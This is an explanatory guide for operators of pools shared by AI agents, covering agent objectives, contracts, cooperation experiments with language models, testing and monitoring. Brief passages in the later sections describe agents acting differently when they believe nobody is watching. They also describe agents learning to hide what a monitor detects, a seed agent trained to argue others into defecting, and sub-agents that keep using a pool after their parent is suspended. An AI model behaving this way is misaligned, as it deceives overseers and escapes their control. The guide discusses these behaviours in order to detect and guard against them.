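Operators who share a pool with other firms usually control only some of the agents that use it. They can instruct or train those agents to pursue total welfare, protect the worst-off, avoid inequality or follow a conditional rule. The best choice depends on how many agents they control and how the other agents respond.

### Owning one, two or three agents out of five

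Suppose a company owns c of the five agents in the pool of GPU-hours and cares only about their combined payoff. Each hour that one of them contributes returns 0.5 × c hours to the company, so the company loses half an hour if it owns one agent, breaks even if it owns two, and gains half an hour if it owns three, whatever the other agents do. A company with three agents should therefore have them contribute all their hours. If each of the three maximised only its own payoff, none would contribute, and the company would have 30 hours instead of at least 45.

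With one or two agents, the choice of objective matters more. In the table, the company's agents start by contributing all 10 hours, and matchers contribute whatever the others averaged in the previous round. The conditional rule is a grim trigger, which stops contributions for good once the pool holds 20 hours or less and contributors no longer gain from it. The figures are GPU-hours per round after contributions settle:

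| Objective or rule | One company agent, four free-riders: the company agent's payoff | Two company agents, three free-riders: group total | Two company agents, two matchers, one free-rider: each company agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (λ above 1/3) | 5 | 80 | 16.7 |
| Worst-off (w above 0.5) | 10 | 80 | 16.7 |
| Inequity aversion (b above 0.5, a at least b) | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Conditional rule | 10 | 50 | 16.7 |

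Inequity aversion does worst here because the company's agents stop contributing when they see one free-rider, and the matchers then stop too. An objective of maximizing total welfare keeps the matchers contributing, but free-riders can exploit a lone agent that has it. An objective of helping the worst-off agent avoids that loss, but two agents with this objective need to be told to start generously, since otherwise each may wait for the other to contribute.

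Only the conditional rule gives a self-interested partner a reason to contribute. If one of the three free-riders in the middle column can plan ahead, it can keep the pool going by contributing its 10 hours. It then gets 15 hours a round, instead of 20 hours in one round and 10 in each round after that.

The objectives lead to even more different behaviour on the overloaded server, where five agents each request 8 TFLOPS and receive 2. An agent with the total-welfare objective would cut its request to the minimum of 2. The server's output would rise from 10 to 11.8 TFLOPS, but the agent's own share would fall to 0.7 while the others got 2.8 each. An agent with the worst-off objective would keep requesting 8, because cutting its request would make it the worst off. On a server without quotas, an operator that gives its agents a total-welfare objective mostly helps its competitors.

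### Whether rules can do without goodwill

Many designers would rather not depend on agents' objectives at all, and consider a pool badly designed if it works only when its members are generous. An operator cannot inspect or rewrite other firms' agents, and users may abandon a considerate assistant if a greedier one earns more. A large enough fine deters every agent that maximises its own payoff, whoever built it, and considerate agents lose nothing.

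In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that people can sometimes write a fully effective contract even if they cannot describe future events in advance. The parties must foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities and commit not to renegotiate, but they can fill in the physical details later. Oliver Hart, John Moore and Ilya Segal disputed the commitment condition, because it is hard to hold people to an agreement that they would both gain from changing.

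Huang, Tharas and colleagues argue, by contrast, that contracts between agents will always have gaps, because some facts cannot be proved to an enforcer, some situations are too complex to describe, and some clauses take too many resources to write or enforce. Self-interested agents will free-ride in those gaps, so the agents' objectives have to cover what the contract leaves out.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much an operator can verify and how heavily it can fine members, not about whether rules help. A platform with complete logs and large deposits from every member is close to the case that Maskin and Tirole describe, while a data pool that cannot inspect its members' records is far from it.

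### States a contract cannot tell apart

Huang, Tharas and colleagues begin their theorem by sorting all possible situations, or *states*, into *cells*. Two states belong to the same cell if the contract's terms cannot distinguish them, so the same rule must apply in both. Using one rule does no harm if the same set of actions is best in every state in the cell. Otherwise, the cell is *incontractible*.

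For example, five agents share 20 TFLOPS under a quota of 4 each and can pass on what they do not use. An equal split is best on most days, but when one agent has to fix an urgent fault, the best split gives that agent 12 and the others 2 each. The agents can tell when a fault is real but the operator cannot, so it has to set the same quotas every day. When there is a real fault, self-interested agents would still keep their 4, whereas agents that care about the group's total benefit would each pass on 2 to the agent fixing it.

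The theorem assumes that, under every rule the operator could adopt, there is some chance of a state in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. It follows that no rule can get such agents to the highest expected total. The shortfall is at least

p × γ,

where p is the probability of the least likely state and γ (gamma) is the smallest loss from any outcome that falls short of the best. Both numbers are positive, but their product may be tiny.

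This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so it matters when the assumption holds. Huang, Tharas and colleagues prove that it holds in two kinds of dilemma. In the first, the evidence looks the same whether or not an agent has defected, so any fine or reward is also the same and cannot affect the agent's choice. In the second, the operator can detect defection but cannot impose a fine as large as the gain from it.

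The theorem does not apply if the contract can cover every relevant state, or if the operator can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. It also does not refute Maskin and Tirole, because it assumes that schemes like theirs are unavailable or fail. Making agents *prosocial*, so that they put weight on the others' payoffs, does not fill every gap in a contract either, because the matching result requires them to know which actions are best. If nobody knows how fast a lake's stock will regrow, agents that care about the group still can't tell which actions are best.

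A fine too small to deter a purely selfish agent can still deter one that cares slightly about the group. In the GPU pool, an agent that withholds 10 hours gains 5 and reduces the group's total by 15. Suppose the operator can fine it at most 4 hours, which go to the other members. A purely selfish agent still withholds, because it gains 1 hour. But the weight λ that an agent must place on total welfare to contribute falls from 1/3 to 1/15. The study's estimate of λ for GPT-5.4 is 0.11, which would be enough, although the true value may be zero.

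### Contracts in words and in code

To test the theory, Huang, Tharas and colleagues used two-player dilemmas with a hidden choice. Each player picked a visible action, to cooperate or defect, and also a high or low level of effort that no contract could mention. The best outcome required both players to cooperate with high effort. Before playing, the two could negotiate a contract. One kind was in ordinary language, and the players knew that nobody would enforce it. For the other, a separate model turned the agreement into a program that enforced it. The table shows how often pairs reached the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged over five models:

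| Instruction to both players | No contract | Contract in words, not enforced | Contract in code, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| None | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish pairs usually cooperated in the visible action but put in less effort. When the researchers removed the hidden choice of effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial pairs shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16. The remaining gap could be due to chance. This fits the theory well.

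Agents may not need prosocial objectives if they can make an agreement. Models with no instruction about whose payoff to pursue (the middle row) nearly always failed without a contract. With one, they reached the best outcome almost nine times in ten, even when nobody enforced it. They put in high effort although the contract could not mention effort. For these models, an agreement achieved most of what a prosocial objective would have. An operator may therefore gain more by letting ordinary agents make an agreement, and by not telling them to be selfish, than by rewriting their objectives.

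The researchers also varied the number of prosocial agents from zero to five in groups of five fishing the GovSim lake. They told selfish agents to maximise their own catch and prosocial agents to maximise the group's. Averaged over all contract types, groups with five prosocial agents caught about 120 tonnes more than groups with none and sustained the fish stock for about four months longer.

Contracts written in words increased the catch by about 30 tonnes, while those written in code did not increase it and, with steady regrowth, reduced it by about 28 tonnes because the agents set limits far below what the lake could sustain. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each member to 1.5 tonnes a month until the stock recovered to 75 tonnes. Once an inefficient contract was in force, agents renegotiated it in only 12% of the rounds in which it was limiting their catch. Enforcement made bad contracts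 harder to escape, so an operator that enforces agents' contracts automatically should make those contracts expire.

Agents' expectations of enforcement also affect their behaviour. In a small test with Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers kept the contract fixed and changed only whether the agents expected enforcement. In the two-player games, agents broke the contract in 4% of cases when they expected enforcement and in 27% when they did not. In the lake fishing scenario, the figures were 51% and 85%, but the contract allowed each agent only 3 tonnes a month when 10 would have been sustainable, which means many of those violations may have been sensible.

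Huang, Tharas and colleagues admit that their remedy is fragile, since a single defector can cause a collapse and gain more than the other agents. Piatti and colleagues saw the same danger when one greedy newcomer joined four established fishers. Huang, Tharas and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code or instructions before working together. Competing firms would have to consent to this, and inspecting the prompt would miss an objective that came from training. The argument for choosing agents' objectives therefore depends on an enforceable rule about who may join.

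### Adding agents that always contribute

An operator that cannot change the other agents may try to influence them by example. Whether this works depends on what those agents respond to.

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated a public goods game in which strategies that earned more spread among players. They replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents. Agents that always cooperated raised overall cooperation but gave the players no extra reason to contribute. A player in a group of five still gained by defecting unless the group's contributions were multiplied by at least five (m = 1). When players could control the agents around them, they made the agents cooperate and kept defecting themselves.

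Only agents that copied the player changed its incentives. If a fraction ρ of a player's k neighbours copy its choice, contributing pays once the growth factor r satisfies

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

In the GPU pool, k is 4 and r is 2.5, so the player breaks even with one copying neighbour and gains with two. The player loses half an hour for each hour it contributes, and gets half an hour back from the hour that each copying neighbour then adds.

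This result depends on an assumption that a shared pool rarely meets. In each game, all the AI agents copy one central player, and they do so immediately. An agent that shares a pool with four owners cannot copy all four. If it matches their average, an extra hour from one owner raises its contribution by only a quarter of an hour, and not until the next round. An operator could come closer to the model by pairing each of its agents with one outside partner and making the pairing known.

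Language models contribute more when their group includes unconditional contributors, probably because many models behave as conditional cooperators. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten play ten rounds of a public goods game with an m of 0.3. Zero, one or two members were fixed contributors, simple programs that always gave everything, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without fixed contributors, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One fixed contributor almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. Showing everyone's individual contributions helped about as much as adding one fixed contributor.

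The agents also predicted what the others would give. When the group included two fixed contributors, they gave less relative to their predictions, which Hu and colleagues interpret as free-riding on a safety net. But agents that only partly match what they expect from others would produce the same pattern without any change in motive. Suppose an agent always gives 20% of its wealth plus half the share it expects from the others. If it expects 40%, it gives 40%. If it expects 60%, it gives 50%, which is more than before but less than it predicted the others would give.

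The improvement disappeared once the fixed contributors were gone. In a final one-off game with nine strangers, agents that had played alongside them gave no more than the other agents did, so an operator should plan to keep fixed contributors in place.

### Agents trained to persuade

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent both to cooperate and to argue for cooperation. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, then placed this "seed" in a team with four copies that had not been fine-tuned. The team played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against another team, discussing and voting on each move. One seed raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%.

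The effect varied with the story. When teams chose between requesting a standard GPU allocation and demanding priority, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80%. In a version about trade tariffs, one seed raised it only from 32% to 36%. After the researchers replaced the seed in teams that had reached 92.6% cooperation, the rate fell to 64.3%, so some of the benefit remained for the rest of the game.

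Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion, because cooperation fell sharply when seeds could announce their vote but not argue for it. However, teams with four silenced seeds cooperated in only 50% of rounds. If all four had consistently voted to cooperate, the five-member team would have cooperated every time, so silencing the seeds must also have changed how they voted. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds' arguments on other agents.

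The majority vote also increases a seed's influence, since a seed that persuades two teammates decides the move for all five. In most shared pools, each agent decides for itself. In a public goods game without a vote, one seed raised the other agents' contributions only from 58.5 to 65.8, and four seeds raised them to 73.4. In a simulated market where agents met in pairs, trade between ordinary agents barely improved until half the population were seeds.

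Other firms can use the same method to undermine cooperation. When the researchers trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. An operator that opens a discussion channel to spread cooperation should expect other owners to use it too.

### Fixed roles or rotating duties

If an operator controls every agent that does a job, it can choose how they divide the work. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, compared a total-welfare objective with a worst-off one in Cleanup, a river-cleaning game like the one Guo and colleagues used. A language model wrote one program to control all ten agents, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly revised the instructions and tools for that model to improve the chosen objective. The table shows averages over two runs:

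| Model that wrote the program | Objective | Total score per step | Equality (1 is equal) | Score of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

Under the total-welfare objective, some agents always cleaned, and they ended with heavy losses because an agent loses a point each time it cleans. Under the worst-off objective, the agents took turns cleaning in three of the four runs. In the fourth, they all switched together between cleaning and collecting as the river's pollution changed. Equal treatment reduced total welfare by only about 1% with Gemini but by 18% with Sonnet, because Sonnet had more trouble programming the coordination.

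In a second game, where agents only shared out apples, maximising the total score was enough to give nearly equal individual scores. Gallego concludes that fairness has to be an explicit objective when a few agents must do work that benefits everyone but lowers their own scores. These results apply to centrally controlled fleets, because no agent could refuse its turn. If the ten agents had different owners, the owners of agents that always cleaned would probably withdraw them, which is another reason to prefer a rota.

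Agents that learn separately have a harder task. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues added the envy and guilt terms from Fehr and Schmidt's model to learning agents' rewards, and found that they could improve cooperation in Cleanup and in a game about harvesting an orchard that regrows. The guilt term encouraged agents to clean, and the envy term led them to punish over-harvesting. In 2020 Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents different weights on their own and others' rewards, and found that training in mixed populations could produce more adaptable agents than training in uniform ones.

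Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced total welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, with *proportional fairness*, the sum of the payoffs' logarithms. On this measure, doubling a poor agent's payoff counts as much as doubling a rich one's. Seven agents learning the game Cleanup collected about 120 apples per episode under proportional fairness, compared with about 40 under total welfare. Under total welfare, only two agents learned to harvest. All seven received the same reward whatever each of them did, so an idle agent got little information about how to improve.

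The total-welfare agents thus did poorly even on total welfare, so the result is evidence about how agents learn rather than about which actions best serve that objective. Training was short, and the researchers have no proof that their method converges. They also found that agents did best with a weight of 0.7 on the others' logarithms and worst with equal weight. An agent that learns from its own experience may therefore need some interest in its own payoff to learn what works.

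In the GPU pool, proportional fairness falls between maximizing total welfare and prioritizing the worst-off. Suppose an agent must contribute all its hours or none, and it adds the logarithms of the others' payoffs, each weighted by 0.25, to the logarithm of its own. It contributes if at least two others do. If the weight is 0.43 or more, it contributes even when no one else does.

Another possible objective is for an agent to choose the action it would want every agent to take, without weighing payoffs against one another. The economist John Roemer calls this a *Kantian equilibrium*. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds a learning method on this idea, in which agents learn only from steps where they all happened to act alike. Agents in identical positions all get the same payoff. Up to 200 agents sustained the GovSim lake with equal catches.

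Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are vulnerable to defection. The rule also fails where agents need to act differently from one another. When four agents compete for two units under the payoffs that Mori and Johnson used, all of them lose if everyone requests a unit or if nobody does. Researchers have proved that more altruism can make the outcome worse in some congestion problems of this kind.

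### Instructing or training the agents

Changing an agent's instructions is quick, and the prosocial prompts of Huang, Tharas and colleagues worked almost perfectly in their two-player games. But the wording needs care, as Willis and colleagues found with the word "collective". A concrete example of the payoff is safer than an adjective. In the example used in the lake prompts, an agent catches 10 fish and the others catch 40, and the agent's reward is 10 in the selfish version and 50 in the prosocial one.

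Training takes more work, but its effects can persist even when an agent's instructions contradict it. Hsing and colleagues put 100 copies of their cooperative model in the simulated market and told all of them to exploit others. The copies completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained copies with the same instructions. This helps an operator whose customers write the prompts. But a customer who wants an agent to bargain hard may not get one, so the operator should disclose what it has trained the agent to do.

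## Testing the mix before deployment and watching it in use

By this stage a designer may have measured the agents, predicted an equilibrium and chosen the rules, but the agents can still surprise them once they share the pool. Reid and colleagues point out that agents which each pass their own tests can fail as a group. The designer therefore has to test the whole group, set up as it will run in practice, over many rounds. For a shared pool, the test has five steps:

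1. List the types of agent the pool is likely to contain.
2. Run every composition of those types.
3. Add partners that the designer did not use while adjusting the rules.
4. Vary how scarce the resource is and how the instructions describe it.
5. Let users switch to whichever type earns most, and see which compositions result.

### Types and compositions

An agent's type is its model, instructions and reasoning setting, because changing any of these can change how the agent plays. The list of types to test should include agents that other firms are likely to bring. An operator that cannot borrow those agents can build stand-ins, for example by giving its own model selfish instructions, but the results depend on how well it has guessed how those agents behave. Scripted partners, such as one that never contributes and one that matches the average contribution, take almost no effort to add.

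Agent types defined by different prompts can still behave alike. Willis and colleagues tested each strategy against all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' moves in a four-player, seven-round game. In the public goods game, the distance between the group-minded and selfish strategies was about twice the typical spread within each set for Claude and GPT, but slightly less than that spread for Gemini. A designer who finds that two types behave alike can merge them and avoid many runs.

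A group of five agents of two types has six possible compositions, since it can contain from zero to five agents of the first type. In general, n agents of t types can form (n + t − 1)!/(n! × (t − 1)!) compositions, or 21 for five agents of three types. These counts assume the agents' places in the pool are interchangeable. If each place comes with a different number of GPU-hours, two types can fill five places in 32 ways and three types in 243.

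### How many runs a test needs

Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so one success is weak evidence. If a composition collapses in 5% of runs, the chance that it survives n runs in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. After 59 runs without a collapse, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that collapse is rarer than 5%. The designer has to define "collapse" before the first run, for instance as a lake with less than 5 tonnes of fish.

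| Types of agent | Compositions of five agents | Runs, at 59 each | Runs with three levels of scarcity and two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 354 | 2,124 |
| 3 | 21 | 1,239 | 7,434 |
| 4 | 56 | 3,304 | 19,824 |

A run with five agents and twelve rounds takes 60 decisions. At one cent per decision, 354 runs would cost about $212 and 1,239 runs about $743, not counting any discussion between the agents. All six settings with three types would cost about $4,460.

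Many experiments use far fewer runs. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each match-up three times and drew their conclusions from averages over many match-ups. At 95% confidence, three runs without a collapse rule out only collapse rates above 63%, and five rule out only those above 45%. Willis and colleagues sampled each composition 200 times, which would rule out rates above 1.5% if no sample collapsed.

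The 95% applies to one composition at a time. To be 95% confident about all six compositions, the designer needs 94 runs of each, or 564 in total. For 21 compositions, the designer needs 118 runs of each, or 2,478 in total. When testing a single composition, a designer who wants to allow for one collapse can plan 93 runs and accept the composition if it collapses at most once, but has to choose this rule in advance. If the designer plans 59 runs and extends the test to 93 only after seeing a collapse, the chance of approving a composition that collapses 5% of the time rises to about 7.5%.

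Willis and colleagues avoided most of the model calls by having models write their strategies as code. Each strategy took about two calls to write, and a computer could then play it in any number of games. Without this, a single 20-round game among 256 agents would take 5,120 calls. The method works for agents that follow a fixed policy, but not for agents that rethink their approach as they go.

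### Partners the agents have not met

Machine-learning researchers test an image classifier on pictures that it did not see in training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, applied the same principle to partners. Their agents could train as long as they liked in each of 21 game worlds, but met the test partners only in the test. The suite had more than 80 such tests, of three kinds. In the five-agent pool, they would look like this:

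- *Resident*: four of the tested agents share the pool with one stranger.
- *Visitor*: one tested agent joins four strangers.
- *Universalisation*: five copies of one tested agent share the pool.

Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others on the group's. In two coordination games, some of the agents trained on the group's reward did as well in training as the selfish ones, but did little better than random play when matched with unfamiliar agents. They had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in the river-cleaning game, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play. In the universalisation test, some agents in a game about chemical reactions did badly when every player was a copy of the same agent, although they had done well together, because each had learned a role that depended on others playing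 different ones.

The main score in Melting Pot is the average payoff of the tested agents, which can reward free-riding. A free-rider that visits four unconditional contributors in the GPU pool scores 30 hours and leaves them worse off, while a contributor in its place would score 25. A designer should therefore also record how the strangers fare, which Leibo and colleagues propose as a secondary measure.

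*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the same design, typically mixing unfamiliar agents with familiar ones. A 2024 contest applied this kind of test to language-model agents (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The 25 teams built agents for five settings, including a strike, haggling between merchants and an alliance between two villages. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the software around it. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on scenarios and partners the teams had not seen.

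The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported much higher scores in practice runs than in the final test, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so the scores are out of date, but a designer who adjusts a pool's rules can also fit them too closely to the scenarios used for testing.

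To test how the agents work with unfamiliar partners, the designer should set aside some partner types and use them only after finalizing the prompts and rules. If the results lead to further changes, those partners are no longer unfamiliar, and the next test needs new ones.

### Scarcity, wording and faults

Many pools work until demand passes a threshold. The language models that shared an energy reserve, for example, kept it intact when regrowth matched their demand and drained it when demand was 20% higher. The designer should test the mix with supply above, equal to and below the expected demand.

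The prompts should use the real pool's names and options, as when measuring objectives, but in more than one wording. Willis and colleagues used four different words for each attitude so that no single word would decide the result. To check for collusion, Reid and colleagues suggest telling some agents that they are in a test, and others that they are in live use or that nobody is monitoring them. If agents contribute more when they believe someone is watching, an ordinary test will make the pool look safer than it is.

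Some runs should also include faults, such as a delayed reply, a garbled message or a missing agent. If the agents permanently stop contributing after one defection, the group can pass every fault-free run, then fail the first time a lost connection is mistaken for a defection.

### When users can switch

The last step can reuse the payoffs from earlier runs, so it needs no more model calls. The designer starts with all types equally common, calculates what each earns on average in randomly drawn groups, makes the better earners slightly more common, and repeats. When Tewolde and colleagues did this for their public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best earner to second-worst as the mix of partners changed.

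In the plain GPU pool, free-riders in randomly drawn groups earn more on average than unconditional contributors and gradually replace them, so this case needs no simulation. If users switching strategies leads to a mix that collapsed in the earlier runs, the pool needs a mechanism even if its present mix works. The designer should try both weak and strong imitation, because Willis and colleagues' results depended on how readily users copied success.

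### Six measures and what they miss

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | Add all payoffs and compare the sum with the best and worst possible | Who gets the benefit |
| Lowest payoff | Take the smallest payoff in the group | Why that agent got so little |
| Gini index | Add the gaps between every agent and every other, then divide by 2 × the number of agents × the total payoff | Whether the exception is a poor agent or a rich one |
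| Time until depletion | Count the rounds until the stock fails | Failure after the test ends, and agents that go short beside a full stock |
| Unused capacity | Measure what stays idle while requests are waiting | Overuse, and whose requests were waiting |
| Effective number of contributors | Divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares of the work | Whether those agents can afford to continue |

Counting contributions is no substitute for measuring payoffs, because more contributions can lower the group's total payoff. In the threshold game of Willis and colleagues, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and everyone gets two units if at least half the group contributes. With five players, the total is 5 units if nobody contributes, 3 if two do, 12 if three do and 10 if all five do.

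Even a healthy total can hide an agent that carries the whole pool. Suppose five agents share a dataset that needs 20 hours of upkeep a day and saves them 130 hours between them. An agent's payoff is the time it saves minus the time it spends on upkeep:

| Arrangement | Payoffs | Total | Lowest | Gini | Effective contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent does 4 hours and saves 26 | 22, 22, 22, 22, 22 | 110 | 22 | 0 | 5 |
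| One agent does all 20 hours, and each saves 26 | 6, 26, 26, 26, 26 | 110 | 6 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Each agent does 4 hours, but one saves 42 and the others 22 | 38, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 110 | 18 | 0.15 | 5 |

The total is the same in every row, and the Gini index is the same whether one agent does all the work or one agent gets more of the benefit. Only the lowest payoff and the number of contributors show when one agent does all the work. If that agent's owner could save more than 6 hours a day without the pool, they would probably withdraw the agent, and the other four would have to supply 20 hours of work or lose the dataset. The designer can check for this dependence by removing each agent in turn and rerunning the test.

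The length of the measurement period also affects the result. A rota looks like one agent doing everything if the designer measures a single turn. Users drained the energy reserve at a steady rate, and it could not meet demand in the tenth round, so an eight-round test would have recorded a success. Leibo and colleagues count negative payoffs as zero when they calculate the Gini index, which hides how much the worst-off agents have lost.

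### Whether game results carry over to a real pool

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments with simple games cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games leave out too much, while complex ones make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models respond to incidental wording, and their training data probably included the classic games. Models may also cooperate only because they are poor strategists, which would falsely reassure designers, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

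The foundation proposes testing individual properties instead, such as altruism, patience, trustworthiness and how easily others can exploit the agent. Researchers would measure each property in many tasks and separately study how it affects groups.

Willis and colleagues chose simple games so that a model's strategy would not depend on how well it copes with a complicated environment, and so that they could check its response to every possible history. They treat their results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions of what deployed agents will do.

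The objection that AI models are poor strategists is now weaker. Most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected until a mechanism made cooperation in their interest, and their written reasoning mostly cited their own payoff and equilibrium play. Written reasoning does not always reflect why a model acts, but the models' choices also changed with the incentives. The objection still applies to some models. Huynh and colleagues found several that contributed about the same amount regardless of the stakes.

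The objections about wording and context are harder to answer. The Concordia teams' scores fell when only the scenarios and partners changed, and the models that Abels and colleagues tested were generous in allocation tests but selfish in games. Games are still more useful for rejecting a mix of agents than for approving one, because a collapse in a game shows one way these agents can fail.

The foundation accepts that simulations can test whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcome. To run such a test, a designer can write down the expected total and lowest payoff for each mix of agents before simulating it. If the predictions hold across several wordings and levels of scarcity, the designer has some reason to trust them in the real pool. If they fail, the designer has misunderstood the agents, even if the pool survived.

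Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then adding complexity as confidence grows. For example, a pool could open with low quotas and a reserve. They refer readers to their earlier report for details (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Test results also go out of date. They describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of rivals, then faces dozens six months later. The operator should repeat the tests whenever the models, their instructions or the number of agents change substantially.

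### What to log and what to watch for

For each agent and round, the log should show what the agent requested, received, used and contributed, along with the level of the shared stock and the rule in force. It should also record the agent's model and the version of its instructions, because an update can change the mix of agents even when their number stays the same. A firm that wants to keep its prompt secret can still report that the prompt has changed.

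Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a lasting identity tied to a responsible owner. When several organisations share a system, each signs the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared log reveals any later changes. Without shared records, each organisation may see only modest use by its own agents, and nobody sees the total.

The pattern of a decline in contributions helps identify its cause. When agents match the average contribution of the others, a single missed round lowers the total once, but a permanent free-rider lowers it round after round. A second fall in a row is therefore a reason to look for a free-rider, although contributions also keep falling if agents give slightly less than they see others give.

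| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Demand exceeds regrowth while the stock still looks healthy | Depletion has begun |
| The total is steady, but fewer agents do the work | The remaining contributors' owners may soon withdraw them |
| Contributors earn less than they would alone | The pool is exploiting them |
| Several agents raise their requests after one does | Agents are racing to take what is left |
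| Failed requests and retries increase | Agents are using up the allowance without getting results |
| Capacity stays idle while requests wait | Agents are too cautious, or have outdated information |

Agents' notes and messages can give an earlier warning, such as when an agent writes that others take whatever it leaves. Reid and colleagues advise developers not to use these messages or the monitor's scores in training, because agents may then learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

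### Lower quotas, separate groups, suspend access

A single firm can take all these steps with its own agents, but firms that share a pool have to agree in advance who may take them.

*The first step is to lower everyone's quota.* This is quick, easy to reverse, and doesn't require the operator to know who is at fault. There may be no culprit, since a pool can fail through many individually reasonable choices. Acting early reduces the catch that the agents have to give up. In the earlier example of slight overfishing on the GovSim lake, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two. At 80 tonnes, one month with a quota of 6 tonnes each restores the stock, and the agents catch 20 tonnes less than the sustainable 50. At 40 tonnes, recovery takes a month without fishing and then a month at 6 tonnes each, and the agents give up 70 tonnes.

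Software can make such cuts automatically. Reid and colleagues describe *circuit breakers*, which slow agents down or pause the whole system when total use passes a threshold. They recommend keeping the threshold secret so that agents cannot exploit it. The operator should still publish the quotas so that agents can stay within them.

*The operator should separate groups if the trouble continues.* On a server, giving the heaviest users a separate allowance protects everyone else. In a public good, the operator should separate only the free-riders. If four agents contribute 10 GPU-hours each and a fifth gives nothing, excluding the fifth leaves the contributors with 20 hours each, as before, and cuts the free-rider from 30 hours to 10. But if the operator splits five contributors into groups of two and three, each agent in the smaller group ends with 10 hours and each in the larger group with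 15, instead of 25.

Suspending an agent's access should be the last step. It can interrupt a user's work and may cut off an agent that only lost its connection, so a person should check the log first. The suspension should also cover any sub-agents the agent has started, which may otherwise keep using the pool. Once the owner has fixed the problem, the agent can return on a small quota, which the operator raises as its record improves.
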